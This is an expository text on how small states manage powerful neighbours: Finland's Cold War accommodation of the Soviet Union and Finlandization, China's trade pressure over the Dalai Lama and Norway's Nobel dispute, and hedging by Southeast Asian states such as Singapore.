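- The state must be rich enough to keep paying in quiet years. Singapore spends 3 per cent of a large GDP, but a poor country could spend a greater share and still not afford the aircraft and ships for a forward defence. Repeated cuts followed by hurried purchases are a warning sign.
- The public has to accept conscription. In 1954 some 500 students protested when the British tried to introduce it. Lee had more success because he was asking people to defend their own country, and he personally persuaded parents to entrust their sons to the army. The strength of that consent is hard to measure, since the main opposition party boycotted the 1968 election and voters had a choice in only seven of the 58 seats.
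- Building the force takes years, and a neighbour may prefer to attack before it is ready. British troops covered most of that period for Singapore. A state without such cover should begin with weapons that are cheap, quick to learn and plainly defensive.
- The attacker's leaders must care about losses and know roughly how high they would be. Saddam had just fought Iran for eight years at the cost of hundreds of thousands of lives, so a few thousand more dead might not have stopped him. A ruler who hears only good news from his generals is no easier to deter.

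## Accommodating a dominant neighbour: Finland and the Soviet Union, 1944–91

In 1944 Finland had just lost its second war against the Soviet Union, and the peace terms limited its army. Its leaders chose to give Moscow what it needed for Soviet defence and to keep control of as much else as they could. The Soviet Union never occupied the country, and Finland was still a democracy with a market economy when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In return, Finland stayed out of Western alliances, turned down American aid and did not condemn Soviet invasions.

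### The armistice of 1944

The armistice of 19 September 1944 brought back the border of 1940, with further losses. The peace treaty of 1947, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty of Peace with Finland* (1948), confirmed the main terms and added limits on Finland's forces:

- Finland ceded Petsamo, its only outlet to the Arctic Ocean.
- It leased the Porkkala peninsula to the Soviet Union as a naval base for fifty years, in place of Hanko, and let Soviet traffic cross Finland to reach it.
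- It owed $300 million in ships, machinery, paper and other goods, payable over eight years.
- Its army could have no more than 34,400 men and its air force no more than 60 aircraft.

Finland also had to drive some 200,000 German troops out of the north. Harriman (1944), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported on the day of the signing that Finland had only two and a half months to put its own army on a peacetime footing. An Allied Control Commission under a senior Soviet official, Andrei Zhdanov, supervised the terms until September 1947. Finland legalized its Communist Party, banned organizations hostile to the Soviet Union and put eight wartime leaders on trial. According to Country Studies, a Library of Congress reference work, reparations took more than 2 per cent of national output a year until 1952.

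### Why Paasikivi expected Finland to survive

Paasikivi, who had led the delegation to Moscow in 1939, became prime minister in November 1944 and was president from 1946 to 1956. His policy became known as the Paasikivi line. Kuusisto (1959) explains in *The Paasikivi Line in Finland's Foreign Policy* that it assumed the Soviet Union wanted security from Finland and did not need to occupy the country to get it. If Finland convinced Moscow that no enemy would attack through Finnish territory, Moscow would let the Finns run their own affairs.

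Paasikivi drew this conclusion from history. He argued that Russia had treated Finland differently from the Baltic countries since Peter the Great because it regarded those countries as a military and economic part of Russia. He saw no point in waiting for the Soviet state to collapse, since any successor would be just as large and close. He also thought the Western powers were too far away to help.

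In the earlier calculation, this was a judgement about V, Finland's value to Moscow. Suppose that p = 0.9, C = 30, B = 10 and V = 60, and that half of V comes from keeping out Germany or another enemy. War is then worth 0.9 × 60 − 30 = 24, which is more than B, so Moscow gains by attacking. If Finland can remove the fear of an enemy on its soil, V falls to 30 and war is worth −3. Trade might also raise B to 20. But if Moscow wants Finland for its own sake, V stays at 60 and war is still worth 24, so even the higher B does not prevent an attack.

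### How Finland changed Stalin's proposal

On 22 February 1948, as communists were taking power in Czechoslovakia, Stalin proposed a treaty with Finland against German aggression, like those he had just made with Hungary and Romania (Stalin, 1948, *Letter to the State President of Finland, Paasikivi*).

In jkpaasikivi.fi's *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948*, the historian Kimmo Rentola says Moscow first told its new ambassador to get Paasikivi to Moscow without revealing that it wanted a military pact. Paasikivi would not go. Soviet officials also prepared a second plan, in which the Finnish communists would arrest opponents and win a majority in parliament, as in Hungary.

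Paasikivi waited until 9 March to agree to talks, and insisted that parliament approve the result. He told Stalin that Finns opposed military clauses because they wanted to stay outside international conflicts. According to *Soviet-Finnish Treaty*, a press report in Papers Past, his delegation had instructions to admit Soviet troops only at Finland's request and to use Finnish troops only on Finnish soil. He stayed in Helsinki, so the delegates had to refer decisions back to him.

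Paasikivi also prepared for a possible coup. Warren (1948), the American envoy, passed on a report that Paasikivi had given the army chief a signed mobilization order for use if nobody could reach the president. Whether a coup was imminent is uncertain. Rentola thinks a coup would have required substantial military force, which Stalin was unwilling to use when he could have a tolerable treaty instead.

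On 26 March Molotov agreed to work from a Finnish draft. By then the delay had helped Finland. Five Western European states had signed a defence pact on 17 March, the Marshall Plan was going through the US Congress, and Stalin was quarrelling with Yugoslavia. Soviet intelligence had also learned that two senior Finnish generals expected Finland to have to side with the Soviet Union in a major war. Because Stalin had obtained this secretly, he had reason to trust it more than public promises of friendship, which any frightened government would have made.

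### The treaty of 6 April 1948

The treaty's full name was the Agreement of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance. Korhonen (1973), a Finnish foreign ministry official, goes through its articles in the commentary *Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance*.

| Clause | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Preamble | Took into account Finland's desire to stay outside the conflicts of the great powers |
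| Article 1 | If Germany or its ally attacked Finland, or the Soviet Union through Finland, Finland would fight on its own territory, with Soviet help if necessary and if both governments agreed |
| Article 2 | The two governments would confer if it was established that such an attack threatened |
| Articles 3 and 7 | Both would follow the aims and principles of the United Nations |
| Article 4 | Neither would join an alliance directed against the other |
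| Article 5 | They would develop economic and cultural relations |
| Article 6 | Each would respect the other's sovereignty and stay out of its internal affairs |
| Duration | Ten years, renewable |

The treaty gave the Soviet Union no new bases. It also did not oblige Finland to fight if Germany attacked the Soviet Union through Poland, whereas Hungary and Romania had to help wherever the fighting was. They also had to consult Moscow on important international questions, while Finland had to do so only about a threatened attack. Korhonen adds that the Soviet Union's allies had a duty to defend socialism, but this duty came in later versions of their treaties. In 1948 the larger difference was that the Red Army was already in Hungary and Romania.

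Stalin said in his *Speech given at the dinner in honour of the Finnish Government Delegation* (1948) that the treaty rested on full equality between a large nation and a small one. A week later Paasikivi wrote in his diary that the Finns would rather have done without the treaty.

Paasikivi then set limits on further concessions. In a secret programme of 1948, summarized in jkpaasikivi.fi's *Paasikivi's red lines*, he ruled out any military service to Russia beyond what the treaties required, and any dependence on Russian trade. Under the programme, parliament and the president would decide who sat in the government. The communist-led alliance lost 13 of its 51 seats in the July election, and Paasikivi appointed a government without it.

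### Porkkala and the Note Crisis

In September 1955 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to return the Porkkala base if Finland extended the treaty for twenty years. Finland agreed and got it back in 1956, almost four decades early. Jašić (2024), in *Finland's Cold War Neutrality*, gives several Soviet motives. Missiles and aircraft had made the base less useful, giving it up was good propaganda against American bases abroad, and Khrushchev hoped to help a friendly candidate in the coming Finnish presidential election. That candidate, Urho Kekkonen, won narrowly and remained president until 1982.

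The weak point of the treaty was Article 2, which did not specify who would decide whether there was a threat of attack. Finnish officials thought that the two governments would first assess the danger and decide whether Finland needed help. The most rigid Soviet officials held that the governments would discuss only what kind of help to send and how much, which meant that Finland would be agreeing to admit Soviet troops by agreeing to talk.

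On 30 October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government sent Finland a note proposing military consultations. The Soviets complained of West German depots in Denmark and Norway, and of plans for a joint German-Danish naval command in the Baltic. Kekkonen heard the news in Hawaii, at the end of a visit to the United States. Time's *Diversion in Finland* reported that he sent his foreign minister home early and went for a swim. In November he met Khrushchev in Novosibirsk and persuaded him to drop the request. The two countries never held consultations under Article 2.

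Historians still argue over whether the crisis was genuine. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a historical essay on Finlandization, sets out both sides. Hannu Rautkallio argues that Kekkonen asked for the note so that he could be seen to save the country before the next election, and that Moscow willingly agreed. Kekkonen's biographer, Juhani Suomi, has been his most consistent defender. The timing is suspicious because Kekkonen's main opponent withdrew on the day of the meeting with Khrushchev. But Soviet leaders could have wanted to help Kekkonen without his asking, and they had worried about German forces in the Baltic for years. On either account, the consultation clause let Moscow frighten Finnish voters without moving troops.

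### Trade agreements with both blocs

Finland sold much of its timber and paper in Western Europe and needed to avoid tariffs that its competitors did not pay. When it became an associate of the European Free Trade Association in 1961, it gave Soviet goods the same tariff cuts. In 1973 it signed a free trade agreement with the European Economic Community (EEC), which Britain had just joined, and a cooperation agreement with the Soviet bloc's economic organization, the CMEA.

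Many in the West took the CMEA agreement as proof that Finland could not run its own trade policy. The Finns saw it as a token concession in return for access to the market that mattered to them. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* suggests that Finland could probably have refused it without serious consequences, and criticizes Finnish leaders for testing Soviet limits too rarely. Their caution had some basis, because Moscow had suspended economic talks in 1958 to show its dislike of a Finnish government. The agreement also required very little of Finland. But if Finnish leaders always conceded in advance, they could not learn which concessions were necessary.

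The government also balanced its purchases. The state power company wanted a West German or American design for the country's first commercial nuclear reactors. The government overruled it and bought two from the Soviet Union as part of a wider trade deal, then ordered the next two from Sweden. Finland did not become dependent on the Soviet market in these years; according to Jašić, the Soviet share of its foreign trade fell from 14 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1970.

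### The military proposals Finland refused

Soviet officials pressed the Finnish armed forces for closer ties and joint exercises in 1974 and 1978, and Finland refused both times. The proposals were far more dangerous than a trade agreement. Joint exercises would have shown Soviet officers how Finland meant to defend itself, which would have raised p. They would also have led the West to treat Finland as a Soviet ally.

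The refusal depended partly on individuals. Lauri Sutela, the commander of the armed forces, sometimes kept the proposals from Kekkonen because he feared the president might give way. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Sutela's predecessor had sought Soviet support and offered in return to interpret the treaty more flexibly. Kekkonen dismissed that commander, ostensibly for going behind his back.

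An earlier warning that Moscow wanted to change its bargain with Finland came after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, when Soviet officials stopped using the word "neutrality" in the two countries' joint statements. They did not use it again until 1989.

### What Finland kept and what it gave up

| Area | What Finland kept | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Contested elections and its constitution | Some freedom to choose its governments, as in 1958 |
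| Economy | Private ownership and Western markets | Marshall aid |
| Defence | Its own army, command and plans | Any alliance with the West |
| Diplomacy | Membership of the UN and the Nordic Council from 1955 | Open criticism of the Soviet Union |

Finland declined Marshall aid in 1947, although parliament's foreign affairs committee wanted to accept it. American credits of more than $100 million made up for part of the loss.

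In the UN General Assembly, Finland abstained on resolutions against the Soviet invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Afghanistan was the most awkward case because the Soviet Union described that invasion as assistance under a friendship treaty, and some observers asked whether it could one day justify invading Finland in the same way.

Finnish diplomats argued that condemning an invasion would not have helped its victims. The West condemned the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia but sent troops to neither. The diplomats' argument is a reasonable defence of a single abstention but a weaker defence of the whole policy, because Finns freely criticized American foreign policy in the same years, and a neutral state looks less neutral when it criticizes only one side.

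### Plans that neither side could see

NATO planners doubted Finland too. According to research that Jašić cites, until the mid-1950s they assumed the Finns would let as many as five Soviet divisions cross northern Finland to attack Norway or Sweden. NATO therefore planned massive nuclear air strikes on Finland to stop the Soviet advance. It later expected Finnish guerrillas to resist.

The Finnish army was preparing to fight the Soviet Union. Jukka Tarkka reports in *Paasikivi's Eastern foreign policy relied on the West* (jkpaasikivi.fi) that the army approved its first operational order against an attack from the east in the summer of 1952. Historians published this only in 2018. For decades they had found only plans against Western threats, and a retired general said that commanders had memorized the plans against the Soviet Union. The secrecy protected relations with Moscow, but it also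 hid the best evidence that Finland would resist from NATO. A state that accommodates one power may have to let the other dangerously misjudge what that state would do in a war.

Soviet records are harder to use because Moscow's archives are largely closed. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Finlandization* (2023), an essay by a former Finnish journalist, says that in the early 1970s the Soviet ambassador secretly ordered the Finnish communists to prepare for a change to socialism. Together with the plans of 1948, this suggests that Paasikivi was only partly right about Soviet aims, and that Moscow would have liked a communist Finland but was unwilling to invade to get one.

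### Why the Soviet Union settled for this

Finland's wartime resistance is the best starting point for explaining why it avoided a communist takeover. Because the Finnish army had held in 1944, no Soviet troops occupied the country outside Porkkala, and Finnish communists could not rely on them as communists in Hungary could. Molotov said in the 1970s that the Soviet leaders had been wise not to invade, because the Finns were stubborn and an invasion would have left "a lasting wound", though in hindsight he may have made the decision sound more deliberate than it was.

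Finland needed more than the absence of Soviet troops to avoid a communist takeover. The Red Army left Czechoslovakia in 1945, but the communists, who controlled the police, took power there in 1948. A communist also ran Finland's interior ministry, but the army, the president and the Social Democrats were ready to oppose a coup.

Stalin left Finland alone in 1944 partly because he wanted his divisions for Germany, and in March 1948 partly because he had several other crises to deal with. Those priorities do not explain why his successors left it alone for another four decades. Swedish neutrality is a better explanation. Kuusisto argues that an occupation of Finland would probably have driven Sweden towards the West and led Norway and Denmark to accept more American military aid. Moscow would have lost more than it gained, and this remained true as long as Sweden was neutral.

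Skilful diplomacy alone can't have been decisive. As Kuusisto notes, leaders in Poland, Romania and Czechoslovakia had ideas about accommodation much like Paasikivi's, yet their countries came under communist rule. But diplomacy did affect the terms of Finland's treaty. If Paasikivi had gone to Moscow when the ambassador invited him, he would have negotiated before the Western defence pact and under much greater personal pressure, and might have accepted a treaty like Hungary's.

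Finland left the arrangement as soon as it safely could. In September 1990, as Germany reunified, Finland declared that the peace treaty's limits on its forces no longer applied and that the 1948 treaty's references to Germany were outdated. The Soviet government accepted this with little protest. In January 1992 Finland and Russia replaced the 1948 treaty with one that had no military clauses.

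## What accommodation does to politics and speech at home

Throughout the Cold War, Finland held contested elections and had no official press censor. Yet by the 1970s Finnish parties were seeking Soviet approval before entering government, and at least one leading publisher had turned down a book that would offend Moscow. Western critics called this Finlandization. Finns imposed much of it on themselves, and historians still disagree about how much the Soviet government required.

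### Where the word came from

Most accounts credit the West German political scientist Richard Löwenthal with coining the word "Finlandization" in the 1960s. Singleton (1981), in *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'*, cites his 1962 article, while a review of Esko Salminen's press history *The Silent Estate* (1996) dates the word to 1966. But Rainio-Niemi (2023), in *Puolueettomuus ja suomettuminen*, traces it to Austria in the early 1950s. In the spring of 1952 the Austrian foreign minister, Karl Gruber, warned his country against copying Finland, which he thought sacrificed a great deal for its relative freedom. He said that the same policy had led to revolution in Czechoslovakia, and that only its remoteness protected Finland. In his memoirs, published the next year, he used the word *Finnlandisierung* for a growing dependence that gradually narrows a country's freedom.

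Chancellor Raab had a higher opinion of the Finnish example. In August 1953 he met Urho Kekkonen, then Finland's prime minister, and asked how well the Soviet Union kept its agreements. Two of Raab's former secretaries later recalled Kekkonen answering that the Soviet Union kept them well, as long as the agreements settled every detail and left nothing to interpretation.

West German conservatives began using the word "Finlandization" in the late 1960s against Willy Brandt's Ostpolitik, his policy of normalizing relations with the Soviet Union and its allies. They feared that American troops would leave and that West Germany would then adapt to Soviet wishes. Franz Josef Strauss, the Bavarian conservative leader, used Finland as a warning at his party's congress in 1972.

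Finns resented the term "Finlandization". Singleton quotes the Centre Party paper *Suomenmaa*, which complained in 1968 that West Germans were ignoring Finland's position for their own ends. Kekkonen, by then president, argued against the term in magazine columns under the pen name Liimatainen, which he shared with several other writers. In 1977 he tried to reclaim the term. He said that if Finlandization meant political compromise with the Soviet Union, then Finland's whole postwar foreign policy was Finlandized, and "We are satisfied with the results".

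Some Western officials came round to his view. Ronald Reagan had once used the word "Finlandization" as a threat, but in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*, he praised Finland as a country that had learned to live close to the Soviet Union. The historian Juhana Aunesluoma distinguishes Finlandization as a foreign policy from Finlandization as an adjustment of domestic politics. Reagan was praising the foreign policy, whereas the reproach was mainly about the domestic adjustment.

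### How Moscow gained a say over governments

A country that accommodates a stronger neighbour can lose part of its self-rule without deciding to. The neighbour shows which politicians it prefers, and they gain an advantage at home because they can get things from it that others cannot. Their rivals start to seek the same approval, and criticism of the neighbour comes to look like disloyalty to the country. Eventually people censor themselves, even though nobody has forbidden them to speak.

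The turning point in Finland was 1958. The communist-led alliance won more seats than any other group in that year's election, but the Social Democrat K. A. Fagerholm formed a broad coalition without it. Soviet leaders thought he was a front for Väinö Tanner, a Social Democrat whom Finland had imprisoned for his role as a wartime leader. They suspended trade talks and delayed sending a new ambassador, and by the end of the year the coalition had collapsed. Finns call this the Night Frost crisis.

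Singleton writes that the government fell on a domestic issue when the Agrarians withdrew. In *"Finlandization" in Action* (1972), the CIA analyst Ekedahl blames Soviet diplomatic, press and economic pressure. Both explanations can be right, because the Agrarians were Kekkonen's own party, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* notes that he disliked the coalition and gave way quickly. His predecessor, Paasikivi, had faced a similar choice about ten years earlier and kept a Social Democratic government in office despite constant Soviet criticism.

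According to Ekedahl, the Finns concluded from the events of 1958 that no government could last if Moscow rejected it, and chose not to test that conclusion again. In the 1970 election, voters moved clearly to the right. Soviet officials indicated that they would not welcome a different coalition, and the same parties formed the next government.

### Competing for Soviet trust

Kekkonen benefited most. In 1960 he told a group of members of parliament that "whoever is against Kekkonen is against friendship with the Soviet Union". The Note Crisis the following year appeared to prove that only he could keep the peace with Moscow.

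The Social Democrats learned from being kept out of government. In 1965 and 1966 Soviet officials bargained with them and agreed to accept their return if they brought the communists in too. Ekedahl reports that the party, which had been anti-Soviet, then moved steadily closer to Moscow's line in foreign policy. By 1978 all six major parties, including the conservatives, supported Kekkonen for another term.

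Finnish politicians, diplomats and business leaders had personal contacts among Soviet officials, each known as a *kotiryssä*, or "home Russian". Even a party that disliked this practice had good reason to seek Soviet backing. Suppose that two rival parties each get a payoff of 10 if neither seeks it. If only one does, that party gets 12 and the other gets 4. If both do, neither gains an advantage and both lose some independence, so each gets 6. Each party is better off seeking Soviet backing whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had sought it.

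In January 1973 parliament passed a special law that extended Kekkonen's term by four years without an election. The constitution allowed such exceptions if five-sixths of the members voting agreed, and the law passed by 170 votes to 28. According to *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* (2022), Moscow would accept Finland's free trade agreement with the EEC only if Kekkonen stayed in office as a personal guarantee. He had become so identified with good relations with Moscow that replacing him seemed to endanger national security and trade.

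Before the 1982 presidential election, the chairman of the Centre Party, formerly the Agrarians, talked to Soviet officials about trade deals that would have helped his party's candidate. When this came out years later, parliament's constitutional committee rejected charges of treason. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* finds this unsurprising, since all the major parties had tried to benefit from their Soviet contacts and a prosecution might have exposed the other parties. The Social Democrat Mauno Koivisto won the election, so Soviet favour could help a politician's career without deciding how Finns voted.

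### When criticism became disloyalty

Paasikivi expected Finns to understand his policy towards Moscow and avoid needless hostility, but he accepted that some would disagree with it. Kekkonen wanted Finns to support the policy. Members of parliament who opposed the 1973 law were defending the voters' right to choose a president, but the prime minister, Kalevi Sorsa, led a campaign that portrayed them as the extreme right.

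Three non-socialist parties were kept out of government in the 1970s for what politicians called "general reasons", a euphemism for an objection from someone powerful. The conservative National Coalition stayed out even after 1979, when it had its best election result up to then. One of the two leading officials at the Soviet embassy would apparently have accepted the party in government, while the other opposed it. When a neighbour's wishes are this unclear, a party's domestic opponents can choose the interpretation that suits them.

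Critics could also suffer personally. Tauno Tiusanen, an economist who described the poor state of the Soviet economy, decided he would be better off leaving Finland.

### Censorship without a censor

Finnish newspapers faced some legal limits. The peace treaty banned organizations that spread hostile propaganda against the Soviet Union, and under a 1948 law a journalist could go to prison for two years for slandering a foreign state, if the president chose to press charges. But editors did most of the censoring themselves. Ekedahl found that Finnish officials frequently made suggestions to them and that Soviet spokesmen added occasional reminders.

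Salminen distinguishes passive self-censorship, in which an editor leaves out criticism because he fears that Moscow will punish Finland for it, from active self-censorship, in which he leaves it out to gain a political advantage. The two can produce the same newspaper, so an editor's motive is hard to infer from what he prints.

The Soviet embassy's press department followed Finnish columns and editorials closely. According to the review of *The Silent Estate*, the embassy needed the department because Finnish newspapers were traditionally varied and independent, and much harder to influence than state radio and television. Salminen also found that many editors saw self-censorship as a way to preserve press freedom, by giving Moscow no excuse to demand more control. This defence is plausible for the 1940s, when occupation was a real danger. It is weaker for the 1970s, because caution had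 grown even though the danger had receded.

A leading Helsinki publisher's decisions about two books by the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn show the change. In 1963 it published his labour-camp novel *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, with a letter on the cover drawn as barbed wire. In the 1970s it decided not to publish *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the camps, and a Swedish publisher issued the Finnish translation instead.

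Such caution can persist after the danger has fallen. Suppose an editor values publishing an article at 3 and sees a 5 per cent chance that it will cause trouble, which he counts as a harm of 100. The expected harm is 5, so he drops the article. If the true chance has fallen to 1 per cent, the expected harm is only 1 and he should publish. But if every editor drops such articles, none of them learns that the risk is now lower.

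The official view of history changed as well. In 1973, on the 25th anniversary of the treaty with Moscow, Kekkonen claimed that Finland could have avoided the Winter War by signing a similar treaty in 1938, which historians can reasonably debate. During the 1970s it also became hard to say in public that the Soviet Union had invaded Finland in 1939, and pupils learned that Finland's independence had been a gift from Lenin.

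Even Paasikivi, the founder of the friendship policy, became an embarrassment when his postwar diaries were due to be published in 1985. They showed that he had bitterly distrusted the Soviet Union. In 1946 he had written that the nation would "have to tolerate lies and deception", and feared that this would destroy its soul. The Soviet ambassador and President Koivisto both tried to stop publication. Sorsa, prime minister again, asked why Finland was sawing off the branch it sat on. The diaries came out in 1985 and 1986, and a Soviet protest was the only consequence.

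### What Moscow demanded and what Finns volunteered

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* mainly blames the Finns, above all Kekkonen, for limiting their own sovereignty. It argues that Moscow backed down when they said no, as it did over joint military exercises. The Soviet diplomat Yuri Deryabin supports part of this argument. He wrote in his memoirs that Finnish leaders knew Moscow sorted them into friends and enemies, and that they used these labels against one another.

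*From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* gives more weight to Soviet pressure, which it says amounted at times to a veto and broke the Soviet promise to stay out of Finland's internal affairs. In March 1970, for example, Finland withdrew at the last minute from a planned Nordic customs union because Moscow objected, although Kekkonen had tried hard to join. Finnish has separate words for what the large power does to the small one (*suomettaminen*) and what the small one does to itself in anticipation (*suomettuminen*).

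We cannot infer from the Soviet retreats that Moscow would also have given way over the governments of 1958 or 1970, because Finns chose when to refuse. They probably refused when the matter was vital to them or when they expected Moscow to give way. Soviet archives from the 1970s, which might settle the question, remain closed.

The evidence against the Finnish leaders is much stronger on speech and history. Moscow might well have punished Finland for joining a Western organization, but it is hard to believe that it would have done so over a schoolbook or a translated novel, and it did nothing of consequence over the diaries. Ekedahl best explains why Finns made both kinds of concession. Moscow applied economic pressure only occasionally after the war and never used force, but Finns knew that it could, and so they came to accept Soviet influence as a fact of life.

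It is also uncertain how far this state of mind spread. The diplomat Max Jakobson thought that it affected the elite and that ordinary Finns were largely immune. *The Finlandization of Finland*, a 2016 article by Pesu and Forsberg, compares the Finnish case with an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model. The 2022 article on the end of Finlandisation cites Pesu and Forsberg for the view that Finlandization was a political culture running through the whole of society. The 1970 election gives Jakobson some support, because the Rural Party, whose leader detested Kekkonen, made large gains.

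### Whether the pattern is only Finnish

The 2022 article treats Finlandization as unique to Finland's history, but others have applied the idea more widely. Rainio-Niemi describes a 1988 book by the political scientist Hans Mouritzen that is mostly about Sweden and Denmark beside Nazi Germany, with Finland as one case among several. She places such cases on a scale. At one end, a small state adjusts flexibly to outside demands and makes its own compromises. At the other, outside pressure feeds domestic power struggles, and the country slides towards more centralized and authoritarian rule.

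Researchers can measure one part of this process by studying how China treats governments that receive the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader. China regularly threatens such governments with a loss of trade. *Paying a Visit* (Fuchs and Klann, 2010) tested whether China carries out the threat, using data on exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade mainly from the size of two economies and the distance between them.

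A simple comparison could mislead, because a government already on bad terms with China might trade less with it and also be more willing to meet the Dalai Lama. The two economists therefore predicted the meetings from the number of Tibet support groups and the Dalai Lama's travel pattern, two factors that should affect trade only through the meetings. They found that countries whose top leaders received him then exported less to China, on average by 8.1 per cent or more, depending on the method.

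*Paying a visit* (2013), the published version, found the effect only under Hu Jintao, who took power in 2002. The effect, the paper found, came mainly from machinery and transport equipment and disappeared in the second year after a meeting. Later work using the customs records of Chinese importing firms also found a temporary fall.

For most countries such a loss is small. A country that sends 5 per cent of its exports to China would lose about 0.4 per cent of its total exports for a year or so if its sales to China fell by 8.1 per cent. A government that stops meeting the Dalai Lama altogether therefore gives up more than the measured penalty seems to justify. But the leaders with most to lose may have refused to meet him, so the study may understate the penalty they would have faced. Leaders may also fear that China will cut off political contact, as it did with Norway.

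### Norway after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident serving an eleven-year prison sentence. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government has no say in who wins. China nevertheless froze high-level contacts, suspended talks on a free trade agreement and tightened inspections of Norwegian salmon. Norway's share of the Chinese market for fresh salmon fell from about 90 per cent in 2010 to about 30 per cent in 2013, though some Norwegian salmon apparently reached China through Vietnam.

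In May 2014 the Dalai Lama came to Oslo to mark 25 years since his Nobel prize. The prime minister, Erna Solberg, and her foreign minister declined to meet him, hoping to repair relations with China. The two countries restored normal relations in December 2016. In their joint statement Norway said it attached high importance to China's core interests and "will not support actions that undermine them". The following summer, when Liu Xiaobo was dying in Chinese custody, the Norwegian government said very little about his case until after his death.

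The 2016 promise has the same weakness as the consultation clause in Finland's treaty, because it does not specify who decides whether an action undermines China's interests. A cautious minister may interpret the promise more broadly than China would.

Norway's ministers accommodated China in what they said and did, but other Norwegians remained free to object, and domestic politics did not follow the Finnish path. Some members of parliament received the Dalai Lama in 2014, newspapers attacked the government for avoiding him, and no party needed Chinese approval to hold office. Norway was also a NATO member far from China, so nobody could plausibly claim that a critical article put its survival at risk.

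### Warning signs and safeguards

Several signs suggest that accommodation is spreading into domestic life:

- Parties with many votes stay out of government for reasons that nobody will state.
- A leader offers personal access to the neighbour as a qualification for office, or supporters say that the country would be unsafe without him.
- Politicians discuss elections or appointments with the neighbour's officials, and no diplomat is present to keep a record.
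- People who defend the constitution or criticize the neighbour hear that they are extremists or enemies of peace.
- Publishers and editors reject work that they would have printed ten years earlier, and can point to no new threat or demand.
- Schoolbooks move towards the neighbour's version of a past conflict.
- Nobody can remember when the government last refused the neighbour something.

Some safeguards follow from the Finnish record:

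- Limit how long one person can hold power. Finland amended its constitution in 1991 so that a president could serve only two consecutive six-year terms.
- Have all parties agree to record and disclose their contacts with the neighbour's officials. A party that stops seeking foreign backing alone may lose to one that doesn't.
- Write concessions precisely and keep them to foreign policy. Kekkonen's advice to Raab about leaving nothing to interpretation was sound, and applies equally to informal promises.
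- Separate what the government says from what citizens may say. Ministers can decline to comment on an invasion and still tell the neighbour that they do not control the press.
- Test the limits regularly on matters where a mistake would cost little, such as a book, an exhibition or a historical anniversary.

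## Hedging between rival powers

Finland accommodated the Soviet Union because no other great power would protect it. Most Southeast Asian governments are better placed, because the United States and China both want their cooperation. These governments trade with China, hold exercises with the American navy and avoid saying which side they would take in a war. This is called hedging, a term scholars took up in the 2000s to describe the region's response to China's rise.

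### Three definitions

In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, the political scientist Kuik treats hedging as insurance that states seek when both the stakes and the uncertainty are high. A hedging state signals that it is not taking sides and spreads its ties among many partners. It also takes steps that offset one another, such as deferring to a power on one matter and defying it on another.

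BiblioAsia's *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers*, a 2008 article on Malaysia and Singapore, sorts hedging measures into two sets. To hedge, a state must use both, one to gain as much as possible from the stronger power while relations are good and the other to limit its losses if they go bad.

Under Evelyn Goh's definition, quoted in The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers*, hedging states "cultivate a middle position that forestalls or avoids having to choose one side". The essay concludes that a treaty ally of one great power cannot really be hedging between that power and its rival.

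Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging*, define hedging more narrowly, as signals that leave the great powers unsure how far a state shares their security interests. They exclude activities that require no sacrifice from the state, so selling palm oil to China would not count unless the seller gave up some security to do it. They argue that an alliance with the United States or a serious territorial dispute with China pushes many Asian states towards balancing instead.

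Which states count as hedging depends on the definition. The last column below shows results from T.wai, an Italian research institute that applies a test close to Lim and Cooper's.

| State | Kuik | The Asan Forum, on the mid-2000s | Test of ambiguous signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Hedges | Hedges | Hedges |
| Singapore | Hedges | Hedges | Doubtful |
| Vietnam | Hedges | Constrained by China | Doubtful |
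| Philippines | Now balances | American ally | Doubtful |

### Whether the term explains anything

Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, warn that hedging becomes ubiquitous if any mixture of engagement and protection counts. The term would then cover most foreign policy and explain very little of it. Japan, for example, is an American ally that arms itself against China but also trades heavily with it, so even Japan would be hedging under the loosest definition. Haacke and Ciorciari would reserve "hedging" for states managing a risk, which is a harm that may never come, and use "balancing" for states responding to a threat.

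The narrow definitions are also becoming harder to apply, because Lim and Cooper's test requires separating security from ordinary business. Korolev (2025), in *When Hedging Fails*, observes that Washington and Beijing both see more security implications in Southeast Asia's economic and diplomatic dealings. A contract for a port or a telephone network can now reduce a partner's trust in the government that signs it.

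Jones and Jenne (2021) argue in *Hedging and grand strategy in Southeast Asian foreign policy* that scholars overstate how deliberate hedging is. Ministries that disagree can produce the same mix of actions without anyone planning it.

Governments rarely settle the question, because almost none admit to hedging. Kuik explains that the word sounds two-faced and that announcing the policy would reveal distrust of a great power. He therefore infers hedging from documents such as defence white papers, including Malaysia's of 2020. He led the team that wrote the Malaysian paper, according to a notice about his book *Theorizing Hedging*, so it is weaker evidence for his theory than a document he had no part in writing.

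A practical test of hedging is what a government has refused each power and what it lost by refusing. A government that has refused neither power anything important may not have faced a hard choice yet.

### Singapore between the United States and China

Singapore moved closer to the United States when the American bases in the Philippines closed in 1992. It took in an American naval logistics command, and in 2001 it opened a naval base that can berth aircraft carriers, although its own navy has no carriers. It later agreed to host up to four American coastal warships and, from 2015, P-8 patrol aircraft that watch for submarines in the South China Sea. The ships and aircraft rotate through Singapore, which lets it avoid calling the arrangement an American base. In 2019 the two governments extended American access until 2035.

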